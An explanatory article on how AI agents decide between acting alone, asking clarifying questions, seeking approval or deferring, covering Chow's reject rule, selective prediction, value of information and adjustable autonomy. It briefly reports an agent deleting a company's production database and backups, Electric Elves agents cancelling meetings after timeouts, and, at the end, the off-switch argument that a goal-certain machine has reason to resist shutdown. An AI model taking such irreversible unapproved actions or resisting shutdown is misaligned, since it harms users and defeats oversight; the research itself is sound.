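# Learning when to defer to humans or ask for help

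## What deferring and asking for help involve

A system that can act on its own can usually also turn to a person. A spam filter can leave a doubtful message for its owner to sort, and a program that reads medical scans can pass a hard one to a radiologist. A software agent, meaning a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line, can stop and message its user. Research on deferring and asking for help studies how such systems should choose, case by case, between acting alone and involving a human, and how developers can train them to choose well. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, trace this question to Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should use decision theory to decide when to act and when to engage its user.

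Suppose a developer's server is running out of disk space, and she tells an agent to delete "the old backups". The agent finds two sets that fit. One holds nightly copies of a database from last winter. The other is a single copy made before a migration two years ago, in a folder with no note of who owns it or whether anything still depends on it. Deleting either set takes one command and can't be undone.

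Ambiguous instructions are common. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on a set of them, with phrases such as "the old one" that match several objects on the machine. The danger of a destructive mistake is real. In Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the founder of the software company PocketOS says an agent deleted the company's production database and backups.

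### Three requests

The agent on the developer's server can ask a clarifying question instead of guessing, such as whether she means the nightly copies or the pre-migration copy. Once she answers, the agent carries on by itself.

The agent can make an approval request instead. After picking which copies to delete, it tells her that it is about to permanently delete the nightly copies from December to February and asks for her permission.

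The agent can also defer, which means handing her the decision. It reports that two sets match and that it cannot tell which one is safe to lose. She may settle the matter in a way the agent never considered, such as buying a bigger disk. "Escalation" covers all three requests and means any move during a task from acting alone to involving a human.

A clarifying question and an approval request can look alike, since both may need only a one-word reply. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks in simulated everyday apps, distinguishes them by how many ways the agent could proceed. If a user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" and the agent finds several shirts, it has to ask which one. If there is only one way to proceed but the price of the replacement has gone up, the agent needs a yes or no. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and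 Zhang, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between a user who acts as a consultant and one who acts as an approver. The agent asks a consultant what she wants from a report, but with an approver it picks a format itself and asks her to confirm it.

The difference matters because an approver sees only the option she is given. A developer who is asked "delete the nightly copies?" may well say yes without learning that a second set exists.

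An agent abstains when it declines to act, whether or not anyone else then decides. If it leaves both sets of backups alone and tells nobody, it has abstained, and the disk fills up. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for messages between people and agents, combines abstention with a handover. The agent declares that it will not proceed and gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence or the limit of its authority, and a coordinating program escalates the matter to a suitable person. CHAP has a separate message for questions in the middle of a task. A support agent whose customer has two orders and mentions cancelling one of them can offer the human a choice of answers, with a default that applies if no reply comes in time. That is sensible for many customer-service questions, but with the backups, a default of "delete" would have the agent delete files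 on a guess if nobody replied in time.

These categories describe what the agent requests, but the person's reply can go beyond the request. Chen and colleagues note that someone asked to approve a higher price may choose another product instead. They also include tasks that turn out to be impossible as stated, such as exchanging a shirt for a size that is out of stock. The agent has to report this and get a new goal, which is closer to deferral than to a simple question.

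### Three things the agent may lack

What the agent should ask for depends on what it lacks. It may lack a fact, such as whether another copy of the nightly data exists or whether some program still restores from the pre-migration copy. It may not know what the developer wants, because "old" could refer to both sets or because she has never said how much history she would give up to free space. Or it may lack authority, because the folder belongs to another team or because nobody has allowed this agent to delete anything on a shared server.

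*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division when it removes information from tasks for agents. The "goal" is the result the user intends, the "context" is the inputs and operating details, and the "constraints" are the permissions and prohibitions. The benchmark makes each of these either ambiguous, so that several readings are reasonable, or missing. For example, it removes the guidance on which data source to trust from a sales-report task, and the ban on certain access from a scheduling request. These categories match the three gaps closely but not exactly. *AM-Bench* would classify uncertainty about which object to use as a matter of context, whereas in the backup case the object is uncertain because it is unclear what the developer wants.

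Missing facts are the gaps an agent can most often fill without help. Wang and colleagues give the example of a procurement manager whose agents each handle a purchase. A missing specification may be in earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. Emails, calendars and notes sometimes contain evidence of what people want, too. But searching cannot fill some gaps, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), builds tasks around them. One database query has to count "quick" pit stops in motor races, but no document defines how short a quick stop is.

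Information alone does not give an agent authority to act. A log might usefully show that the developer emptied this same folder last month, but the agent would still need permission to empty it now. Missing prohibitions also tend to be hard to notice. An agent that finds two matching sets of backups will probably notice that it needs to ask a question, but it can break an unwritten rule without any warning because its instructions look complete.

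So a request can fail to get the information the agent needs. If the agent asks the developer which set she means and she answers "the pre-migration one", the agent knows the target but still doesn't know who owns the folder.

Sometimes the agent doesn't notice a gap in its understanding of the task. OpenAI (2025) gave the example of "clean up my desktop" in a since-replaced version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. An assistant that responds by deleting every file has misunderstood the task. OpenAI advised the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 version, emphasizes judgment in situations that instructions do not address. If the agent knows exactly which files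 to delete but types the wrong path, a clarifying question would not prevent the mistake, though an approval request that showed the exact command might.

### Under-asking and over-asking

An agent under-asks if it acts alone when it should have asked, and over-asks if it asks when it should have acted alone. Both are judgments about the decision at the time it was made, so the outcome does not settle them. An agent that picks one of the two backup sets at random and happens to be right has still under-asked. Trinh and colleagues criticize most benchmarks for giving a lucky guess at a missing requirement the same score as a careful question. Likewise, if the developer replies "yes, the nightly ones, obviously", that does not by itself prove the question was unnecessary.

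An agent that never defers or asks for help is fast, and it may be good enough on tasks where mistakes do little harm. On other tasks, its user must either accept its errors or check everything afterwards. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that an automated system repeats its errors at scale. Checking everything means redoing much of the work she delegated, and in the case of the backups, the check comes too late.

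An agent that always asks leaves every decision with the person and adds the work of reading its questions. Trinh and colleagues remark that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the job by hand. Wang and colleagues study one person overseeing several agents, where a question that an agent could have answered from its own records may delay another that only the person can answer.

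Constant asking may not even be safe. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists ways in which approval prompts fail. They can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered. People can also get used to them, misread the risk, or approve whatever the agent confidently recommends without checking it. If the developer has already approved forty harmless file operations that day and then approves deleting the pre-migration copy, her approval is very weak evidence that she wants it gone.

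### Calibration, and why it is only half of what a system needs

To ask at the right times, an agent needs some idea of how likely it is to be wrong. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it handles 100 deletion requests, and each time it puts the chance that it has the right files at 90%. If it is right in about 90 cases, it is calibrated. If it is right in only 70, it is overconfident and will tend to act alone when it should ask. If it is right in 98, it is underconfident and will ask people for help it doesn't need. A single deletion can't show whether the agent is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many cases together.

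A confidence estimate can be calibrated and still be of little use for deciding when to ask for help. For example, an agent might receive 200 requests, half about the developer's own machine and half about a shared server. It picks the right files for 95% of the requests about her machine and 65% of those about the server, so it is right in 160 cases, or 80%. If it states 80% confidence every time, it is calibrated over all 200 requests, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which ones to pass on. If it instead states 95% for her machine and 65% for the server, it is still calibrated, and it can focus its questions on the server requests, where it is wrong more often.

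Even with a perfect estimate of its chance of being right, an agent needs more information to decide when to ask for help. Suppose it is about to delete some files and correctly estimates a 90% chance that they are the right ones. If the candidates are temporary files that the server can rebuild overnight, a one-in-ten chance of deleting the wrong ones hardly justifies a message. If one of them is the only copy of the customer records, the same risk is not worth taking to save a colleague two minutes. The cases differ in their stakes, the size of the loss if the action turns out to be wrong, and in their irreversibility, the degree to which the action's effects cannot be undone or can be undone only with great effort or expense.

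DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju accordingly say that good escalation requires a system to have a calibrated sense of its own accuracy and to weigh the harm of an error against the time a question would take from a person. The greater the harm relative to that time, the surer the system should be before it acts alone. Weighing harm against time is also not enough by itself. An agent that treats deletion as dangerous but cannot tell its likely mistakes from its safe choices has to ask about every deletion, which recreates the problem of the developer saying yes for the forty-first time.

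Authority fits this picture less well than facts and wishes do. The agent may be 99% sure that the other team would not miss the folder and still lack the authority to delete it, because permission also determines who is responsible for the result. One could count an unpermitted deletion as a loss in itself and keep everything in one calculation, or treat permission as a rule that no degree of confidence overrides. The two approaches lead to different decisions when the agent is very sure and the rule is inconvenient.

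### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical researchers start from assumptions about penalties and probabilities and work out the best policy. For instance, Wang and colleagues assume that the human always answers correctly and that the system knows how likely a search is to succeed, and derive when an agent should search, ask or do other work. These results show what a system should do if the assumptions hold, but they cannot show that any real agent knows the probabilities it would need.

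Researchers can use recorded human decisions to test models on thousands of cases at little cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use hotel bookings, loan applications, film ratings and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. A language model predicts the recorded outcome and then chooses whether to act on its prediction or escalate. This isolates the choice to escalate quite well. But the record stands in for the human and counts as correct, so the design cannot show how well a tired or hurried person would have handled the case.

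Trials with people can show whether handing cases over improves the final decisions and whether people examine what a system sends them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine permission prompts. The testers knew they were in a study and had none of their own files at risk, which is a common limitation of such trials.

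In robot experiments, objects can break and a person has to be nearby to help. Researchers can measure how often the robot needs help and whether it completes the task with that help, though mostly on tasks simple enough for a laboratory.

One advantage of testing language models and agents is that researchers know what is missing, because they removed it themselves. Some tests examine only a model's stated confidence, or how it responds when penalties change. Others let an agent carry out a task. Trinh and colleagues give their agents a tool for asking a human questions, with another language model playing the human. Ji and colleagues run agents in sealed environments and compare the files and services before and after, so they can detect when an agent deletes the wrong object, regardless of what it reports. However, a simulated human replies immediately and never loses patience, and each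 result is specific to the models tested.

Records from deployed systems cover work with real consequences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents. Usage records on that scale can show how often agents stop and how often people step in, but they rarely show what would have happened if an agent had asked at a different time. Incident reports describe single failures in detail. They prove that a given failure can happen, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it does without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

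## How error costs set the threshold for acting alone

Research on when a machine should hand over a decision goes back to check-reading machines. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, analyzed systems that recognize printed digits and symbols. Worn printing and electrical noise make some characters ambiguous, and a misread digit can enter the accounts unnoticed. Chow therefore let the machine reject a character for special handling, such as a second scan or a check by a person. He also worked out when it should do so. The 1957 paper and a 1970 sequel are reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (IEEE Press, 1977).

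### Chow's rule

Suppose the agent in the backup example is about to delete some files. Let p be the probability that it has picked the right ones, L the loss if it has picked the wrong ones, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly the developer's time. Assume for now that she always answers correctly. If the agent acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the cost is c. It should therefore act alone only if

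(1 − p)L ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c/L.

The right-hand side, 1 − c/L, is the deferral threshold. Chow wrote it with three weights, for an error, a rejection and a correct reading, and his version reduces to this one when the weight for a correct reading is zero.

Suppose interrupting the developer costs $20. If the files are temporary and losing the wrong ones means $100 of rebuilding, the threshold is 1 − 20/100 = 0.80. If one of the files the agent might delete is the only copy of some customer records, worth $10,000, the threshold is 0.998. An agent that is 97% sure should delete in the first case, where the expected loss from deleting is $3, and ask in the second, where it is $300.

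The highest chance of error at which the agent should still act alone depends only on the ratio c/L, the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. In this example, it falls from one in five to one in 500. When the stakes are low enough, asking may never be worthwhile. With two sets of backups to choose from, the agent's better guess is wrong at most half the time, so a $20 question is never worth asking if a mistake costs less than $40.

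It is hard to check whether an agent meets a high threshold. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below one in 500, a developer would need about 1,500 comparable decisions without a mistake. Few agents have that track record for deleting customer data.

### When the human can be wrong

The developer may also make mistakes. If she is right with probability h, and her mistakes cost as much as the agent's, asking has an expected cost of c + (1 − h)L. Asking is better than acting alone when

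(h − p)L > c.

When the human is right with probability h instead of always, the confidence below which an agent should ask for help falls from 1 − c/L to h − c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the cost of a mistake. Suppose an agent is 97% sure, a mistake costs $800, and asking costs $20. Asking a perfect human would save an expected 0.03 × 800 = $24, so the agent should ask. If the human is right 99% of the time, the expected saving drops to 0.02 × 800 = $16, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should act alone.

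| Loss if wrong | Threshold, perfect human | At 97% | Threshold, human right 99% of the time | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.80 | act | 0.79 | act |
| $800 | 0.975 | ask | 0.965 | act |
| $10,000 | 0.998 | ask | 0.988 | ask |

As the stakes grow, the threshold approaches h, not 1. If being right is all that matters, an agent that is more reliable than the person should never ask, however high the stakes. (This calculation doesn't cover whether the agent has permission to act.) Habitual approval is also worthless under this formula. If the developer says yes to whatever the agent proposes, the final decision is right exactly as often as the agent is, so h equals p and the $20 spent on asking is wasted.

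The h in the formula is the person's accuracy on the current case, which can be far from her average. The developer almost certainly knows which backups she meant by "old", but she may not know whether another team's program still reads from the folder. Learning to defer addresses this by training a system on a particular expert's record, so that it can estimate where that expert does better.

### When some mistakes are worse than others

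So far we have assumed that all mistakes are equally serious. Chow's 1957 paper allowed for differences. In its example, misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk in the middle of an amount is easy to spot.

In general, the system works out the expected loss of each action it could take, picks the action with the smallest, and asks for help if even that loss is greater than c. Suppose that wrongly deleting the nightly copies would cost $500 and wrongly deleting the pre-migration copy would cost $10,000. To delete the nightly copies without asking, the agent has to be at least 96% sure that they are the right target. To delete the pre-migration copy, it has to be at least 99.8% sure. If it is 97% sure in each case, it should go ahead with the first deletion and ask about the second.

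When the losses are unequal, the best action may not be the one most likely to be correct. If the agent is 90% sure that the developer meant the pre-migration copy, deleting that copy has an expected loss of $1,000, while deleting the nightly copies has an expected loss of $450. An agent that had to delete one or the other and couldn't ask would do better to delete the nightly copies, even though she probably didn't mean those. Asking her is better than either, because a question costs only $20.

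### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule needs the costs L and c in the same units, and often nobody can supply them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead fix an acceptable error rate and let the system decide as many cases as it can without exceeding that rate. This approach, called selective prediction, relies on two quantities.

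Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which equals its error rate if every mistake counts as one. The agent in the earlier example is right on 95 of 100 requests about the developer's own machine and 65 of 100 about a shared server. If it handles all 200, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 20%. If it handles only the requests about her machine, its coverage is 50% and its selective risk is 5%.

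Sorting cases by confidence and moving the threshold down the list traces a risk-coverage curve, with one point for each threshold. The curve's shape depends on whether the confidence score puts the likely mistakes at the bottom. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes, a system that hands over cases in random order has the same error rate at every coverage level. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One was the network's largest output, and the other measured how much the network's answer varied over repeated runs with random parts switched off. When each score was used to select the 60% of photographs to keep, the error rate on those photographs was 10% with the simpler first score and more than 20% with the second.

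Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets this area as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random. Deployed systems don't pick coverage at random, so a score with a better area can still be worse at the one setting a user needs. The areas are also not always comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which refers uncertain cell images for review, warns that its normalized area is slightly larger than an unnormalized integral would be.

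Setting a target error rate implicitly sets the cost of an error relative to the cost of asking for help. Franc and colleagues proved that three goals lead to the same kind of strategy: minimizing total cost, maximizing coverage under a limit on risk, and minimizing risk at a required coverage. In each case, the best system acts when its expected loss is below some threshold and abstains when it is above. Chow's 1970 paper shows how to find the implied relative cost. Along the best possible curve, the number of errors avoided by abstaining on one more case equals c/L, the cost of a question divided by the cost of an error. If abstaining on another 100 cases would avoid two errors at a company's chosen setting, the company has implicitly treated an error as costing as much as 50 questions.

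### Guaranteeing a level of risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked whether a system could guarantee no errors on the cases it chooses to answer. They assumed that one rule, out of a known set of candidates, labels every case correctly. In their strategy, the system keeps all the candidates that fit the examples seen so far and answers only where they all agree. Since the true rule is among them, the answer can't be wrong.

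An agent could treat instructions the same way. It would list every reading of "the old backups" that fits what the developer has said, and delete only files that all the readings include. Here the readings don't all include the same files, so the agent would ask.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that when a system that guarantees zero errors has a finite set of candidate rules, the share of cases it abstains on shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. With infinitely many candidates, this result can fail. For rules that separate two categories with a straight boundary, they constructed a distribution of cases on which any such system must abstain every time. They also showed that the system can still decide a useful share of cases under milder distributions, such as mixtures of bell-shaped clusters.

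This approach depends mainly on the assumption that the true rule is among the candidates the system considers. An assistant that takes "clean up my desktop" to mean deleting every file may never have considered the right reading, and agreement among wrong readings doesn't prevent the error. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) dropped the assumption and aimed only to match the best available rule on the cases the system handles itself. Even this requires a computation too hard to do exactly, so they approximated it.

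Geifman and El-Yaniv's method works with any trained classifier and doesn't assume that a perfect rule exists. The user chooses a target error rate, such as 2%, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, then supplies a fresh sample of m labelled cases.

1. Sort the sample by the classifier's confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold, and count the errors among the cases at or above it.
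3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate for such cases. This is the rate at which so few errors would turn up by luck with a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of rounds, about log₂ m.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, which keeps more cases. If not, try a higher one. Each round halves the range that is left.
5. After k rounds, output the last threshold along with its bound.

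The bound in the third step makes this a guarantee, but it is conservative. The algorithm divides δ by k, the number of rounds, because it tries many thresholds and one might look good by chance. With 5,000 sample cases, there are 13 rounds. Suppose δ is 0.001 and 1,000 cases lie above a trial threshold, five of them errors. The observed error rate is 0.5%, but the bound is about 2%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image recognition with δ at 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time overall. With a 1% target, it kept 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The error rate stayed under the bound in all their reported tests. Coverage fell much further on harder tasks. With a 2% target on ImageNet, where the network had to name the right category on its first guess, it kept only 26% of the images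 and left the rest for someone else.

Laveen Kanal's 1974 survey of pattern recognition, also in the IEEE Press volume, observes that machines for reading postal addresses could reject a substantial share of letters and still be worthwhile because they sorted so many others correctly. A user is less likely to be satisfied with an agent that hands back three quarters of its work.

### Counting errors and weighing them

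A guarantee of at most 1% errors allows ten mistakes in 1,000 deletions. If all ten destroy temporary files worth $100 each, the total cost is $1,000. If one instead destroys the $10,000 customer records, the total is $10,900. Both outcomes satisfy the guarantee, because it limits only the number of mistakes.

A threshold on confidence can also lead the agent to ask about the wrong cases. If the agent is 99% sure about both a temporary file and the customer records, the threshold treats them alike, although the expected loss is $1 for the first and $100 for the second. Geifman and El-Yaniv acknowledged that they had studied only losses of zero or one, and called for extensions to other losses and to separate control of false positives and false negatives. The natural fix is to rank cases by expected loss, (1 − p)L, instead of by the chance of error. Franc and colleagues prove that this ranking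 is enough to construct the best strategy.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept Chow's rule and extended its guarantees. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that a different approach, based on ratios between probability distributions, can reproduce Chow's rule for any cost of rejection. *When should we trust the annotation?* applies Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to identifying molecules from their mass spectra, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses coverage and selective risk in training language models.

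For high-stakes decisions, the more important change is in what researchers can certify. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers any loss with a known maximum, so a $10,000 mistake can count a hundred times as much as a $100 one. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses past cases to guarantee how often a system will be wrong on new ones. Because a system that never acts makes no errors, it meets any limit on risk. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) therefore pairs the limit with a guarantee on how often the system acts. It also includes the standard for a correct decision in the certificate, whereas earlier work took that standard as fixed.

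Rare disasters are hard to measure even when errors are weighted by their losses. If an agent makes one catastrophic mistake in every 1,000 decisions, a sample of 300 decisions has about a 74% chance of containing none. The average loss in such a sample is misleadingly low, so any valid upper bound on expected loss has to allow for disasters that don't appear in the sample. Caution reduces the evidence further because the agent makes fewer decisions alone. In simulations, *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) found that larger penalties on errors consistently raised accuracy and lowered coverage, and that the risk-coverage curve can break off as coverage nears zero.

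### Where the rule's assumptions fail

Chow's rule assumes the costs are known, but an agent looking at an unlabelled folder doesn't know whether it holds rubbish or the only copy of something. It can still apply the rule by using the average loss in place of L. Suppose a wrong deletion usually costs $100, but there is a 1% chance that the folder is irreplaceable and the loss is $10,000. The average loss is $199 and the threshold is 0.90, so an agent that is 97% sure should go ahead. If the chance is 10%, the average loss is $1,090 and the threshold rises to 0.98, so the same agent should ask. Even a modest chance that the folder is irreplaceable can therefore change the decision, and an agent that doesn't consider this possibility will set its threshold too low without realizing it.

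The cost of asking also depends on the case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x). For example, waking a developer at three in the morning is more disruptive than asking her when she is already in the conversation.

The rule also assumes that p is accurate, but p only has to be accurate enough to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. At a threshold of 0.998, however, even a small error in p can change the decision. An agent that claims 99.9% confidence but is right only 98% of the time would calculate an expected loss of $10 on the customer records when the actual expected loss is $200.

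Chow showed in 1970 that if a system's probabilities are correct, a designer can calculate its error rate from how often it rejects cases at each threshold, without checking any answers. Two years later, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tried this in simulations with probabilities estimated from data, and the calculated error rates were too low. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category.

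Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee avoids part of this problem because their method measures errors directly and uses confidence only to rank cases. But the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the sample. If the threshold was tuned on requests about the developer's own machine, the guarantee no longer applies once the agent moves to a shared server.

Chow's machines read one character at a time, and the rule treats each decision separately. But an agent's decisions often depend on the same uncertain assumption. Suppose an agent has 50 files to delete, each worth $100, and is 97% sure it has understood what "old" means. Asking a question costs $20. Each deletion has an expected loss of $3, so an agent that correctly applies the rule file by file never asks. But if it has misunderstood the word, all 50 deletions are wrong. The expected loss for the whole batch is 0.03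 × $5,000 = $150, so the agent should spend $20 to ask what "old" means before deleting anything.

Finally, the rule assumes that an answer comes at once. If the disk will fill up at midnight and the developer is asleep, waiting for her might mean an outage that costs $500. Adding this to the cost of asking raises c to $520, and the threshold for the customer records drops from 0.998 to 0.948. The agent that is 97% sure should now delete them without asking, although the deletion is just as permanent. This conclusion follows only if deleting and waiting are the agent's only choices. If it can prevent the outage by moving some temporary files, it can ask her in the morning.

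## The value of a human's answer and the cost of waiting for it

Chow's rule weighs the cost of asking a question against the chance and cost of a mistake. It leaves out what the agent gains by acting and the option of doing nothing, and it assumes an instant reply. Decision theorists had a more general tool by the 1960s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) explained how to calculate the value of learning something before making a choice. This value of information is the expected improvement in the decision, before subtracting the cost of getting the information.

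### Pricing one approval

Suppose an agent wants to run a cleanup script on the developer's server and estimates a 90% chance that the script is safe. Running it is worth $10 if it is safe and does $50 of damage if it isn't. Running it without asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $4 on average, and not running it is worth $0.

Now suppose the agent asks for approval, and the developer can tell whether the script is safe. She approves a safe script and rejects a harmful one, so the result is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = $9 on average, minus the cost of asking. Her answer is worth 9 − 4 = $5, and the agent should ask only if asking costs less than that.

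The whole $5 comes from the one case in ten in which she says no. If no answer she could give would change what the agent does, her answer is worth nothing, even if the agent would learn a lot from it.

In general, if an action gains B with probability p and loses L otherwise, a correct answer is worth the smaller of pB and (1 − p)L. It saves an agent that would otherwise act an expected loss of (1 − p)L, the quantity in Chow's rule, and gives an agent that would otherwise hold back an expected gain of pB. With the script, the value peaks at $8.33, when the agent is 83% sure and acting is worth as much as holding back, and falls to 50 cents when the agent is 99% sure.

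If asking takes no time or other resources, getting an answer can't lower the agent's expected result, because the agent could always ignore it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for AI assistants. Their proof assumes that asking doesn't change which actions are available or how much they are worth, an assumption that fails when the assistant has to wait for a reply.

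If the benefit of a safe script shrinks by $1 for every hour it waits, and the reply takes t hours, asking is worth 0.9 × (10 − t) dollars, while running the script at once is still worth $4. Even if the question is free, acting alone is worth more once the reply takes longer than about 5 hours and 33 minutes. If the interruption costs $2, that threshold falls to 3 hours and 20 minutes.

Raising the stakes can change what an agent should do when it can't ask, as well as these break-even times. If a harmful script does $500 of damage, running it without asking is worth −$41, so an agent that can't ask should leave it alone. A $2 question is now worthwhile if the reply comes within about 7 hours and 47 minutes. After that, the agent should give up on running the script. As long as leaving the script alone costs nothing, the agent should not run it unapproved, however long the reply takes. That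 condition didn't hold for the disk that fills up at midnight. The calculation also omits quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping an irreversible choice open when the agent will learn something before it has to choose.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

Eric Horvitz applied this reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then start setting up the appointment, ask her whether she wanted help, or do nothing.

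Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, since the software can act or hold back and the user may or may not want the action. If the software has only those two choices, it should act once the probability that the user wants the action passes one threshold. If it can also ask the user through a dialog, which has its own utilities, there are two thresholds. The software holds back below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

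When asking about the $10 script costs $2, the agent should ask if p is between 0.20, where pB equals the cost of asking, and 0.96, where (1 − p)L does. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore ask. If the developer is presenting to a customer and an interruption would cost $9, the agent should not ask however sure it is, because her answer is never worth more than $8.33. It should run the script if it is more than 83% sure and otherwise leave it alone. Raising the cost of asking therefore leads the agent to drop some actions and take others without approval when it would otherwise have asked.

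Horvitz let these utilities vary with the situation. An unwanted window bothers someone more when she is concentrating or when it covers her work. LookOut also timed its offers, using the length of a message to estimate how long the user would want to read first.

### Taking control back

A user at her screen will probably answer a dialog, but other people may be driving or asleep, so the agent has to plan for getting no reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked on this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* because their own software assistants had handled it badly.

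The Electric Elves system gave researchers at the University of Southern California personal agents that rescheduled meetings, volunteered people for talks and ordered lunch. An early version learned from examples when to leave a decision to its user, but it then waited indefinitely for an answer, even when none was coming and colleagues were standing in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. One agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't answered within the limit. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

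Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers. They write "ask the human, wait five minutes, then decide alone" as H(5)A. The letter D stands for a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting, so HDA means asking, postponing, and finally deciding alone. To compare strategies, the agent needs the expected quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the price and effect of buying time. Waiting until time T and then deciding alone has the expected utility

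∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)],

where P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the accumulated cost of waiting. (Their version also lets the qualities change over time.)

Suppose a reply is equally likely at every moment. Another minute of waiting brings a reply with some small probability r, and a reply improves the decision by Q_H − Q_A, so the expected gain from that minute is r × (Q_H − Q_A). The agent should take control back at the time T when the harm from waiting another minute starts to exceed this gain.

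For the cleanup script, the improvement is $5. Suppose waiting costs one cent a minute at first, and this rate doubles every ten minutes. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at an hour for someone on a handheld device and five minutes for someone at a workstation. If replies take an hour on average, a minute of waiting is worth about 8 cents, and the agent should take over after 31 minutes. If they take five minutes, a minute is worth $1, and the agent should wait up to 66 minutes. The agent should therefore be more patient with the person who answers quickly, although it will rarely have to wait that long.

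If the cost per minute stays constant instead of rising, the agent needs no time limit, because waiting is either always worthwhile or never worthwhile. An agent that was right to ask should therefore leave the decision with the human indefinitely, as Scerri and colleagues also conclude. Whether the cost is constant or rising, a fixed five-minute limit would be right only by luck.

Giving someone more time to reply is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the harm it causes. In the case that Scerri and colleagues plot, extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because someone who almost never answers won't use it and someone who answers promptly doesn't need it. Each further postponement of a meeting annoys the other participants more, so the agents' planning software allowed at most three. Users could also forbid particular actions, such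 as an agent making any decision without them in the five minutes before a meeting.

Ten people used the finished system in the second half of 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these were delayed or cancelled, usually more often by the agent than by the user, so both agents and people made real decisions. The counts don't measure how many postponements were mistakes, and the planning assumed that any human reply was correct.

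*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using such strategies to govern when today's agents act, ask or return control, and lists what the models would need to cover: uncertain results from tools, reversibility, permissions and whether a human is available. Reversibility matters most for the last step of H(5)A, when the time limit passes and the agent takes back control. A wrongly postponed meeting can go back on the calendar, but deleting the customer records is permanent. With the full disk, the agent could move temporary files to gain time, and a user's constraint could rule out deletion throughout.

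### The off-switch game

So far, the human's answer has been valuable because she may know something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether this could also give a machine a reason to accept being switched off. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist, since it can't reach the goal once it is off.

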